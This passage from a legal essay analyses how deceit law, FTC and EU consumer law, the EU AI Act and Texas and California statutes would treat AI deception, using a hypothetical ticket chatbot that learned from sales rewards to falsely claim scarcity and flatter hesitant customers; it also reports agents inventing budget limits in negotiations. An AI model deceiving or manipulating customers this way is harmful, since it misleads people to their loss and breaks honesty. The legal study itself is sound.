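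In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), Justice Moshinsky ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million without ruling on the ACCC's allegations about the company's state of mind. He considered a ruling unnecessary and doubted that the evidence was sufficient. He did find that Trivago had designed the website and algorithm intentionally, "in the sense of not accidental". He imposed the penalty under two related sections, on misleading price claims and on misleading the public about services. He estimated that consumers had lost about A$30 million and had clicked about 57 million times on green offers that were not the cheapest. Trivago had called none of its officers or employees to give evidence at the trial, and it had lost its appeal in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020).

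The design of Coscia's program helped to prove what he had planned, whereas Trivago's algorithm mattered because it showed that the website's claims were untrue. The price comparison would have been just as damaging if a learned system had produced the ranking, but the argument about quality might have been harder to answer. Because the experts knew the inputs to Trivago's algorithm, they could say that it ignored whether breakfast was included. If a learned system had read the full description of every room, the ACCC might have needed further tests to show that it was not favouring better rooms.

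### Innocent errors, average listeners and silence

A rule that ignores intent can apply to people who did nothing wrong. In *CHS Tour Services v Team4 Travel* (2013), an Austrian travel agency stated in its brochure that certain hotels were available only through it on certain dates. The hotels had agreed to this, and the agency had checked. The hotels then broke the agreement and gave rooms to a competitor, which made the brochure false. The EU's Court of Justice held that if a practice is misleading under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a court need not also ask whether the trader fell short of professional diligence.

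The law partly makes up for ignoring intent by making the consequences milder. An order to correct a brochure is a fairly light burden on an honest trader, and heavier sanctions often depend on state of mind. For example, the FTC can seek civil penalties from a company that breaks one of its rules on deceptive practices only if the company knew, or circumstances imply that it knew, that its conduct was unlawful. In Australia, deliberateness is one factor in the size of a penalty. But Trivago's penalty was not mild. The company put its profit from the misleading conduct at about A$1.7 million, and the court's main concern was to set an amount that would deter Trivago and others.

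These rules also judge a statement by how an imagined listener would understand it. If that listener is too gullible, almost any advertisement breaks the law, and if he is too shrewd, many real customers go unprotected. The standard of the average or reasonable consumer works tolerably well for a television advertisement that everyone sees. But a chatbot writes for one person at a time and may treat susceptible users differently from everyone else, like the therapy-style chatbot that Williams and colleagues tested.

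Both American and European law can judge a practice aimed at a particular group by its effect on an ordinary member of that group. European law requires the group to be "clearly identifiable" and its vulnerability to be one the trader could reasonably have foreseen. A developer could argue that it never foresaw a group that its model identified during training. That argument would be weak if testing before release would have revealed the pattern.

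Finally, a seller who is liable for every wrong number may stop giving numbers. The materiality requirement reduces this risk by excluding errors that would not affect anyone's decision. The FTC also generally does not act against obvious exaggeration that nobody takes seriously, and it does not require sellers to mention every fact a customer might like to know. Sellers can qualify their claims if customers will notice and understand the qualification. Australian law exempts news publishers from section 18 for most of what they publish. A general-purpose chatbot is hard to place in this scheme because its developer sells a service, but many of its answers have nothing to do with selling.

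### The ticket chatbot under the 1983 test

The first element of the FTC's test is easy to prove when the lookup shows forty seats and the chatbot writes that two remain, because that is an express false statement. The true claim about row F can also mislead, because it leaves out the rest of the hall. Literal truth saved Samuel Bronston from a perjury conviction, but it would not protect the ticket seller, because the FTC looks at the overall impression.

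The second element is how a reasonable customer would understand the claim. She would take a precise number from the seller as fact, since she has no seating plan of her own. "Two seats remain" would not pass as ordinary sales talk, though "these are selling fast" might. The chatbot made the false claim to hesitant customers, so the test is how a reasonable person in their position would take it. Showing that decisive buyers got the right number should therefore not help the seller much. A disclaimer at the bottom of the page that the chatbot may make mistakes would probably not correct the impression.

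The FTC presumes that express claims are material. The training records would support that presumption, because the developer rewarded sales and the model learned to make the claim to hesitant customers. The seller could try to rebut it, for instance with an experiment showing that such customers bought just as often when they heard the true number. Offering refunds would not be a defence, although it might persuade the agency to pursue other cases instead.

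The same test gives less obvious results when the facts change. If the lookup is out of date and the chatbot repeats its figure of two, the seller has still made a false and material claim, even though the mistake was honest. If the lookup shows forty seats but a tour operator has just bought thirty-eight of them, the chatbot's claim that two remain is true by luck. The chatbot still had no evidence for it, and the FTC treats advertising without a reasonable basis as deceptive because a factual claim usually implies that the seller has grounds for it.

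The compliment about the customer's ear for music is a harder case because it is closer to an opinion than to a fact. The FTC generally does not challenge opinions unless they misrepresent their basis, imply a fact or are "not honestly held". To use that last ground against the chatbot, the agency would have to show what the chatbot, or someone at the company, really thought of the customer's ear.

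## Whose intent counts when an AI system says something false?

A customer who bought a ticket because of the false seat count would probably lose a claim in deceit, since no manager knew the count was false. If a human clerk had read "forty" on his screen and said "two", he would have been lying, and his employer would normally have been liable for the customer's loss. Replacing the clerk with a chatbot seems to remove the lie without changing what the customer was told. Scholars have suggested that courts could presume the missing intent, treat intent as a label for certain kinds of conduct, look for it inside the company, or infer it from tests of the chatbot's behaviour.

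### Presumed intent and reasonable care

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from the view that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way that people do. People who use these programs might therefore escape liability wherever it depends on intent. Ayres and Balkin would prevent this with methods that the law already applies to people and corporations.

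Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. American tort law similarly treats a person who knows his act is substantially certain to cause an injury as if he had wanted to cause it. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, courts would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program had acted reasonably. Stricter duties would stay as they are. For example, a company that used software to do the work of a trusted financial adviser would still owe its clients the highest standard of care.

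Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers a person's state of mind mainly to protect liberty and to avoid deterring harmless speech, the concern in *Counterman v. Colorado*. A program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself for fear of a lawsuit. They also consider the objection that listeners have an interest in what AI systems produce, and reply that American law does not protect a malicious libel just because somebody might want to read it. This reply is less convincing, because a company afraid of liability may withhold accurate answers along with false ones.

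In the ticket case, the presumption helps the customer with only part of her claim. A hesitant customer who reads "two seats remain" will foreseeably believe it and hurry, so a court would presume that the chatbot intended this. But deceit also requires that the speaker did not believe the statement, and the presumption can't establish that because it covers only the foreseeable consequences of a statement. The reasonableness standard would help her more, because a court could well find it careless that the developer rewarded completed sales and nobody checked what the model told hesitant customers.

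But this standard does not quite fit the essay's principle that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care" by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. An employer is generally liable for a lie a clerk tells in the course of his work, however carefully it trained and supervised him. If the ticket seller is liable for what its chatbot says only when the seller was careless, it has reduced its liability by replacing the clerk. To avoid that result, a court would have to presume that the chatbot knew what the lookup showed, and Ayres and Balkin do not spell out such a presumption.

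### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without finding a mind behind it. In their view, the law uses intent to decide which promises are binding, who deserves blame and which risks call for stricter duties. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, the court enforced the sale of a farm regardless of what the seller privately meant, and courts convict corporations of crimes although corporations have no minds. Gervais and Nay conclude that a court should ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the particular rule and, if so, attribute that conduct to the person or company behind the system. Nay founded Norm Ai, which sells AI agents for legal and compliance work, so he has a commercial interest in how the law treats them.

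Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to test whether AI agents show the behavior that courts treat as evidence of intent in people. In one, they had an agent build a web server with a login system and obstructed it with missing software, permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. In fifty runs, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It hardly ever repeated a failed command and usually tried another approach, sometimes in another programming language. It succeeded more often with all four faults active than in the mildest condition, apparently because small fixes could not work and it had to start over.

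In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. The buyer's agent had instructions to keep the cost down, stay flexible and get access to the source code, while the seller's agent had to maximise revenue and protect the company's intellectual property. Every negotiation ended in agreement. While negotiating, the agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

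The server experiment has little bearing on deception, because its agent kept to its stated goal, whereas nobody gave the ticket chatbot the goal of claiming scarcity. The negotiations are more relevant, because the agents made false statements that no one had asked for. But the article does not report how often this happened, and human negotiators also bluff about their budgets. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, built and ran both experiments and did the initial evaluation of the results, with little human steering.

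The article proposes five factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional:

- how far the system chose its own actions
- whether it kept pursuing an objective despite obstacles
- whether its design led people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
- how risky the setting is

The ticket chatbot scores fairly high on the first three factors. Nobody told it to invent scarcity, it did so whenever a customer resisted, and customers had good reason to trust the seller's own website. The fourth factor is an odd test of intent, because a person's conduct does not become more deliberate when his motives are hard to reconstruct. It makes more sense as a rule of evidence. A company should not benefit from being unable to explain its own system, and Gervais and Nay would let courts draw conclusions against it. The fifth factor favours the seller, because the chatbot sells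 concert tickets, not medical or banking services.

The factors have no weights, so two judges could easily reach opposite results. But if a court did treat the false count as intentional, agency law would supply most of what the customer still needed to hold the company liable. A company is generally liable for misrepresentations by an agent it has held out as speaking for it. The customer could then win a claim for deceit even though no manager knew the count was false.

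Some scholars would go further and make AI systems legal persons. Gervais and Nay reject this because a court cannot usefully punish or deter a program, any money would come from the developer or deployer, and people could use the program's legal status to shift blame. Personhood would also give a chatbot rights, such as owning property and suing, that a misled customer's claim does not require. Proposals for "law-following AI" would give AI agents legal duties without making them persons. Attributing intent for one legal purpose does not have the side effects of personhood, and the same conduct could count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a criminal trial.

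They compare AI systems with animals, whose keepers can be liable for harm the animals cause without a court having to decide what the animals intended. The comparison is a good argument against personhood, but it also casts doubt on their own proposal. If the law can hold a dog's owner liable without attributing intent to the dog, it may not need to attribute intent to a chatbot either.

### What the programmer or the company knew

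A more traditional approach is to ask what the people behind the program knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades between computer programs. B2C2's programmer had set an extreme fallback price for its trading software to use if it had no market data. About nine months later, a fault at Quoine, which ran the exchange, left the software without market data. Trades went through at roughly 250 times the going rate, in B2C2's favour, and Quoine cancelled them.

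Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the traders on the other side had made a mistake that B2C2 knew or should have known about. According to Ashton, the judges considered the programmer's state of mind because the software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. They asked whether he had known that anyone who accepted the fallback price would be doing so by mistake, and whether he had designed the program to exploit that. Quoine could not prove this, so it lost. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the prices.

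The majority's question works for a price that a programmer typed in, but no one typed in the ticket chatbot's false count. Asking what the programmer knew therefore fails for the same reason as the claim in deceit. Lord Mance's question would help the customer more, because any reasonable ticket seller who saw "forty" in the database and "two" in the message would realise at once that something was wrong.

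American courts sometimes combine what several employees knew and attribute it to the company, as a federal appeals court did in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals. At the ticket company, a support worker might have seen complaints about half-empty halls, while an analyst had noticed that the chatbot kept telling hesitant customers that two seats remained. Neither would know that the chatbot was inventing scarcity, but a court might find that the company did. Some American courts, however, have refused to infer fraudulent intent by combining what several innocent employees knew.

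Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would add technical records to the evidence. They treat the goals built into a system as evidence of what its makers intended, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what the makers could foresee, and its safety features as evidence of how much care they took. They call this a "permeable" legal fiction, because a court would examine the system as though it were an agent in order to assess the humans behind it. Rewarding a model for getting around copyright protection would be direct evidence of an intent to infringe. A broad goal, such as maximising engagement above all else, would suggest recklessness or negligence at most.

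The ticket developer's reward for completed sales is one of the broad goals. The conversation logs would be more damaging because they contain the number forty next to the false message. Mukherjee and Chang would also count some of what a model learned from its training data as a warning to its developer. This goes too far unless courts limit it, because a model trained on much of the internet has learned something about almost every risk. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that courts would still have to work out the limits.

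A Georgia court examined the company's fault in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and the chatbot falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding a gun-rights group and embezzling its money. While the lawsuit was pending, Ayres and Balkin cited it in arguing that it makes no sense to ask whether a language model acted with actual malice. The judge instead looked for evidence that someone at OpenAI had known of the false statement or that the company had been careless. She found neither, given the company's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a program known to make things up, but the judge replied that his argument would make developers liable however careful they were.

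OpenAI also won because the journalist had not believed the summary and Walters had not shown that it caused him any loss. A ticket buyer could show both belief and loss. She would also have better evidence of carelessness, because the developer had rewarded the outcome that the false statement helped produce.

### Defining intent from behaviour

If nobody at the company knew about the false counts, a court could still ask whether the chatbot itself acted with intent, if it had a definition of intent that did not require a mind. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives one. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent, were that other action guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Someone who waters her plants intends to make them grow, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. A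 man who burns down his garage for the insurance money may know that the fire will destroy his neighbour's car, but under this definition he does not intend to destroy it, because he would still have reason to burn the garage if the car were certain to burn anyway.

The formal version compares an agent's policy, π, with an alternative policy, π̂. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Let Y be the outcome in question, W a set of situations, and EU the agent's expected utility, or average score. In slightly simplified notation, the agent intends Y in the situations W if

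EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂; Y ← Y(π) in W).

The left side is the score the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is the score it would expect from the alternative if, in the situations W, someone fixed Y at the value it would have under the actual policy. The definition also requires that no smaller set of outcomes or situations would satisfy the inequality, which excludes side effects and things that would have happened anyway.

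Suppose the chatbot talks to 100 hesitant customers. Thirty would buy regardless of how many seats the chatbot said were left, thirty would buy only if they thought seats were scarce, and forty would not buy at all. If a sale counts as 1 and anything else as 0, writing "two" to everyone scores an average of 0.6, and writing "forty" scores 0.3. If the thirty customers who respond to scarcity were certain to believe that two seats remained even when the chatbot wrote "forty", the truthful policy would also score 0.6, and the chatbot would have no reason to prefer the false one. The chatbot therefore intended the false belief as a means to the sale.

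If the guarantee covered only twenty-nine of those customers, the truthful policy would earn 0.59 and the inequality would fail, so the chatbot intended the false belief in exactly thirty cases. If the false message had sold more tickets only because it was shorter, guaranteeing the belief would have left the truthful policy at 0.3, and the false belief would have been a side effect.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. Formally, agent S deceives agent T about a proposition φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes φ, and S does not believe φ. The paper also defines belief by behaviour, so an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false.

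An expert could test the chatbot's belief by changing the number in the lookup. If the chatbot writes "two" to hesitant customers whether the lookup shows two or forty, its statement does not depend on how many seats remain, so under the definition it does not believe that two remain. Deception requires only that the chatbot lack the false belief, so the expert does not have to show that it believes the true number. Lord Herschell's test for deceit similarly covers a person who makes a statement without believing it.

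The arithmetic above assumes that the chatbot aims at what its developer rewarded, which may be wrong. Ward and colleagues discuss a program trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program was rewarded for getting the coin, but when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right. Likewise, a developer's decision to reward sales is poor evidence of what a chatbot aims at, even if it is good evidence of what the developer wanted.

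For this reason, they also give a definition that does not mention utility. An examiner makes the outcome certain and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the outcome was part of the reason for the policy. They tested this by asking GPT-4, an OpenAI model, whether someone having a heart attack should chew aspirin. It told the user to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They conclude that it had intended to get the user emergency help.

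The test can also misidentify intent. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the request look dangerous, but the definition, applied naively, implies that the model had translated the text in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that the definition may attribute intent to anything that adapts. A thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, so it would count as intending to warm the room. They prove that the behavioural and formal definitions agree for an agent that makes the best choice under every possible change to its environment and prefers one policy to another only when it gains by doing so. A real chatbot probably does not meet these conditions, so the proof does not guarantee the test will work on one.

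Ashton offers a broader definition, based on legal cases. An algorithm directly intends a result if it meets four conditions. It could have acted otherwise, it could observe or infer the result, it could foresee causing it, and it either aimed at the result or had alternatives that it expected to be less likely to cause it. Read literally, the last condition covers the neighbour's car, since leaving the garage alone would have been safer for the car. This is closer to the law in one respect, because English courts can find murder where death was a virtually certain side effect, as when someone blows up an aircraft to collect the insurance. A ticket seller could avoid liability under the definition from *The Reasons that Agents Act* by showing that false beliefs were a by-product of short messages, but might still be liable under Ashton's.

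### What a court would have to test

To apply a behavioural definition to the ticket chatbot, the court's expert would need a working copy of the system from the day of the sale, with the same model, instructions and access to the lookup. An updated model would be weak evidence because, as Ashton points out, the law judges intent at the time of the act. The expert would also need the conversation logs to establish what counts as hesitation and how real customers responded to different seat numbers, since the court could not reasonably ask the seller to keep misleading customers as an experiment.

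The expert could then run the same conversation many times, changing one thing at a time. In one version, the customer has already paid and asks how many seats are left. If the chatbot gives the correct number, making the sale was probably part of its reason for giving the false one. In another version, she still hesitates but says she has heard that only two seats remain. If the chatbot drops the scarcity claim and tries something else, creating that false belief was probably also part of its reason for making the claim.

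GPT-4's refusal to repeat its translation shows how the second version could mislead. A sentence about scarcity may change the chatbot's reply for some unrelated reason, or the chatbot may agree with whatever the customer says. The expert would need to test several wordings and run control conversations in which the customer mentions something irrelevant. The parties could also argue about whether to compare the chatbot's reply with truthfully writing "forty" or with saying nothing about seats.

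None of this would produce certainty. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks for deception in every possible situation, but they applied it only to two tiny games and warn that the method might not be practical for larger problems. A chatbot can have more conversations than anyone could test, so the expert would have to rely on a sample. A regulator might pay for this work, but a customer suing over one concert ticket would not.

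Even a clear finding about the chatbot's intent would not settle who is liable. Ashton notes that in criminal law, a person who helps or encourages an offence is an accessory only if someone commits the offence, and a program cannot commit a crime. The customer can rely on the chatbot's intent only if the law attributes it to the seller, as it would a clerk's.

### Careful developers and convenient delegation

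That step could be unfair to a careful company. Suppose the developer had penalised false seat counts in training and found none in thousands of test conversations with hesitant customers, yet the chatbot falsely told one customer that two seats remained. If a court attributes the chatbot's intent to the company, the company has committed fraud although nobody in it did anything wrong. This may be acceptable for compensation, since employers already pay for their clerks' lies on similar terms. Punitive damages and criminal penalties are much harder to justify, because they are meant for people who made a blameworthy choice.

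Refusing to recognise any intent has the opposite drawback. A seller that would not dare tell a clerk to lie about tickets running out could buy a chatbot trained to close sales, avoid reading the transcripts and plead ignorance. Gervais and Nay expect this excuse to become less credible as evidence accumulates that AI agents deceive people when it serves their goals. In high-risk settings, they would let courts treat a failure to test as a sign that the company preferred not to know. But selling concert tickets is not high-risk, and a small seller that bought its model from someone else may really not have known that it would deceive customers.

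Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said on 25 September 2026 that he would resist describing AI agents as actors that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own", according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He suggested that the developers who instruct the agents should be liable. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool, and that audit trails from recent incidents had shown AI systems carrying out their instructions.

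Ferguson's argument does not fit the ticket case, where no one instructed the chatbot to lie. His conclusion could still be right, because the developer chose the reward and could have tested the result. His agency, the FTC, also loses little by rejecting talk of machine intent, since it can prove deception without proving intent, whereas a customer suing for deceit must prove it. The behavioural definitions depend only on whether a system changes what it does when someone changes its circumstances, not on whether it has a will or desires.

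A bill that US Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023 suggests a compromise. As Ayres and Balkin describe it, the bill would remove the mental element from securities violations involving AI and make the responsible person strictly liable unless he "took reasonable steps" to prevent them. Under a similar rule for tickets, the customer would not have to prove what anyone knew, and the seller would have to show what it had done to stop false seat counts. A filter that compared every number in a message with the lookup would cost the seller little, and a court might not accept much less. If a false count got past a good filter, though, the customer would bear a loss that she could have recovered if a clerk had told her the same lie.

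## How do current AI statutes define deception and manipulation?

The misled ticket buyer has had to rely on laws made for human speakers and companies. Since 2019, Europe, China and several American states have also adopted rules specifically for AI systems, most of them since 2025. These rules differ on whether they require intent to deceive and on how serious the harm must be, so a chatbot that breaks one of them may comply with the rest.

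### What Article 5 prohibits

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and bans a few practices altogether. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator. Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation and deception, applies when an AI system:

- uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques"
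- has "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour
- does so by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made
- causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

Nobody may market, supply or use a system that meets all four conditions. The ban applies to both deployers and providers. The Act defines a provider as a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

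The original 2021 proposal was much narrower, covering only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort someone's behaviour, which seems to require a purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts that the European Parliament then pressed to add manipulative and deceptive techniques. Parliament's 2023 text also contained the words about objective or effect.

The Act does not define most of these terms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its interpretation in guidelines in February 2025. It formally adopted them that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act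 authoritatively.

### Techniques that nobody intended

The Commission applies the word "purposefully" in Article 5 to manipulative techniques but not to deceptive ones. It counts a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed to undermine a person's free choice or "objectively" aims to. The ban therefore covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. A system might learn to do so from training data full of manipulation, or from human feedback that can reward manipulation, as the models that Williams and colleagues trained on thumbs-up ratings did. The word itself suggests a narrower reading, in which somebody must have had a purpose. Under that reading, Article 5 would not cover the ticket seller, just as a claim in deceit would fail against it, because nobody planned the false seat counts.

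The Commission defines a deceptive technique as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their choices. It adds that systems may learn such techniques "simply because this increases their performance" at the task they were built for. The ticket chatbot learned to falsely claim scarcity in this way.

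Under the guidelines, a generative system that "incidentally" presents false information, or hallucinates, may fall outside the ban, particularly if the provider has warned users about its limitations, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. The guidelines treat incidental manipulative behaviour similarly if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

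The ticket seller's false seat counts appear only with hesitant customers and always make seats look scarcer. Random errors, like a clerk's misreadings, would also appear with other customers, and some would make seats look more plentiful. This pattern is evidence against the seller's claim, which it would no doubt make, that the false counts were hallucinations.

Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, supports the Commission on one point by explaining that a provider or deployer need not have intended to cause significant harm. But the recital also discusses when one can assume an intention to distort behaviour, which would be odd if that intention were irrelevant. A defendant could cite this passage to argue for a narrower reading that requires it. The article itself gives a better answer, because it treats "objective" and "effect" as alternatives. The Commission concludes that intent to distort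 behaviour is enough but not necessary.

### Distorted decisions and significant harm

The Commission assesses material distortion using the average-consumer test from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, so a likely effect is enough, but the influence must be substantial. If the manipulation is highly personalised, regulators can also assess its effect on a particular individual instead of an average member of the targeted group. This would help with a chatbot that manipulates only the few users it has identified as susceptible.

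The ticket buyer probably meets this condition. Because she believes that two seats remain, she cannot make an informed choice about whether to wait until tomorrow, and she buys when she otherwise would not have. Recital 29 protects "common and legitimate" commercial practices such as advertising, but the guidelines describe lawful persuasion as relying on relevant and accurate information. The compliment about her ear for music is a less clear case. The guidelines' examples of manipulation include a system that secretly reads customers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy, so a compliment timed by similar means might count.

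Her case fails because the harm isn't significant. The Commission counts financial loss as harm but tells regulators to consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how vulnerable its victims are and how many people it affects. Scale is relevant under the guidelines, but the individual effects should always be "material and significant in each case". A €20 overpayment is neither, even if 10,000 customers each made one and lost €200,000 in total. A refundable overpayment on a concert ticket is also much less serious than the Commission's examples, which include self-harm, injuries and fraudulent products that cause heavy losses.

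Article 5(1)(a) does not require intent, but in judging whether harm was reasonably likely, regulators are also supposed to consider whether the company could have foreseen it and what it did to prevent it. The guidelines give the example of a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise dangerously, without rest or water. Even if the provider did not intend this, the ban applies if the chatbot can distort users' behaviour in such a harmful way and the provider has not taken appropriate precautions.

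### Vague terms and a high threshold

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) criticised Parliament's draft for leaving its central terms undefined and proposed definitions based on behaviour. Under these definitions, a technique is purposefully manipulative if three conditions hold. First, the system had an incentive to change someone's behaviour, meaning that doing so increased its reward in training. Second, it acted with intent, meaning that an observer can understand it as planning how its action would affect some objective. Third, the person was largely unaware of how the system was trying to influence them.

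The ticket chatbot fits this definition fairly well, since sales increased its reward and customers did not know why it mentioned scarcity. But Franklin and colleagues admit that covertness is an imperfect sign of manipulation, because a person can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it. The Act avoids this problem because the recital also covers people who know a system is trying to influence them but cannot resist.

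They also wanted the Act to cover preferences as well as behaviour. A system could gradually change what someone wants and affect their decisions only much later, when the link would be hard to prove. The Commission's guidelines partly address this criticism, because they cover the formation of opinions and beliefs and don't require the harm to appear at any particular time. The guidelines also supply many of the missing definitions. But a company facing a fine of 7% of turnover can't safely rely on non-binding guidance, and terms such as "objectively aim" and "incidental" will themselves need interpretation.

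Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, is more worried about harm that builds up slowly. A therapy chatbot might reinforce a user's despair over months of conversation without any single message looking serious. The Act covers cumulative harm, but Krook doubts that it will prevent harm of this kind. One example in the Commission's guidelines is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and contributes to suicidal behaviour. Even so, causation would be difficult to prove. The Commission excludes harm from outside factors that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen, such as trouble in a user's personal life, and people who confide in a therapy chatbot often already have such trouble.

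The usual defence of the high threshold is that Article 5 isn't meant to be the only safeguard. The Commission wants regulators to interpret it narrowly because its fines are the Act's highest, and points out that consumer law has no comparable harm threshold. This defence is convincing for ticket sales, but less so where the harm has little to do with a purchase, as in Krook's example.

### Texas and intentional aims

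Texas moved in the opposite direction from the EU, from effects towards intent. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) observed that a Texas bill and Colorado's AI law both arguably drew heavily on the EU's approach. A summary by TCJL, a Texas business group, describes a draft that would have banned deceptive techniques with the "effect of materially distorting" behaviour, almost a copy of Article 5. *HB 1709*, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, would also have required developers to investigate and inform the state's attorney general if they knew or should have known that a high-risk system posed a risk of "deceptive manipulation or coercion of human behavior".

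A replacement bill, *HB 149*, was narrower. As introduced in the Texas Legislature, it provided that an AI system "shall not intentionally use Deceptive Trade Practices", which would have raised the question of what it means for software to act intentionally. The clause does not appear in the enacted chapter, which has been in force since 1 January 2026 as part of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*. The chapter's section on manipulation forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to harm themselves, harm another person or commit a crime. It does not mention false statements or impaired decisions.

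This wording matters for chatbots like the therapy-style one that Williams and colleagues tested, which gave harmful encouragement to susceptible users. Suppose a company trained such a chatbot on user ratings and released it, and it encouraged a user to injure himself. Under Article 5, a regulator would ask whether the chatbot was likely to have this effect and whether the company had taken precautions. In Texas, the company could reply that it had aimed only for good ratings. Evidence that managers read the transcripts and did nothing would weaken this defence, but the managers could have known about the harm without aiming for it.

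The Texas Legislature also made the rule hard to enforce. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. If the company fixes it, explains how and changes its policies where necessary, the case cannot proceed. Otherwise, penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not. Further daily penalties apply if the violation continues.

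There are reasonable arguments for requiring intent. The law applies to "run-of-the-mill Texas companies" as well as large developers, according to the Tech Policy Press article *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*. A small business that buys a chatbot can easily know whether its own aim is to encourage crime, but predicting the chatbot's every effect on every user is much harder. The law also protects a company that discovers a violation through its own testing, which removes one reason to avoid testing. The drawback is that requiring intent excludes most of what a learned system does without anyone asking for it.

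### Chatbots that pass as human

Other laws address only the false belief that the user is talking to a person. California's bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, has been in force since July 2019 and requires several mental elements. It prohibits a person from using a bot "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity", but only if the person also acts "for the purpose of knowingly deceiving" someone about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable.

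Suppose the ticket seller calls its chatbot Sophie and gives it a photograph of a woman. A prosecutor would have to show that the seller chose the name and photograph to make customers think Sophie was human, and that it did so in order to deceive them about the content of the chatbot's messages. The seller could answer that it only wanted a friendly website and believed the seat counts were accurate. The section would not apply if the page stated plainly that Sophie was a bot, even if the seller had ordered the false counts. Schwartz (2019) writes that lawyers will quickly notice several significant limitations in the law.

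A customer cannot sue directly under California's bot law, but Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* notes that claimants may try to rely on it through the state's unfair competition law. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) proposed amendments to the bot law, but a committee held the bill back that August.

California's *SB 243* (2025) takes a different approach to companion chatbots, which are built to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Whatever its intentions, the operator must give clear notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was human. Most of the law's duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. They include keeping a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm.

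SB 243 probably would not apply to Sophie, because it excludes chatbots used only for customer service (Skadden, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, 2025). The exclusion might no longer apply if the seller redesigned Sophie as a concert companion that remembered customers' favourite bands and asked about their week.

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers almost any system intended to interact directly with people. The provider must design the system so that users learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. California's SB 243 also uses a reasonable-person test, but its duty applies only if such a person would be misled, whereas the EU duty applies unless such a person would already know. If the evidence about Sophie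 were evenly balanced, the provider would have to disclose in the EU, but a Californian regulator would not have shown that a duty existed, even if SB 243 covered her.

Telling users that they are talking to a machine may do less than legislators hope. It does not tell Sophie's customers how many seats are left, for example. Krook cites an experiment in which some people still took a chatbot for a human after the researchers had identified it as a chatbot, and evidence that labels can deepen users' trust in a system. The Commission says labels can reduce the risk of deception, but accepts that Article 5 could still apply to a properly labelled chatbot.

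### Rules on emotional manipulation

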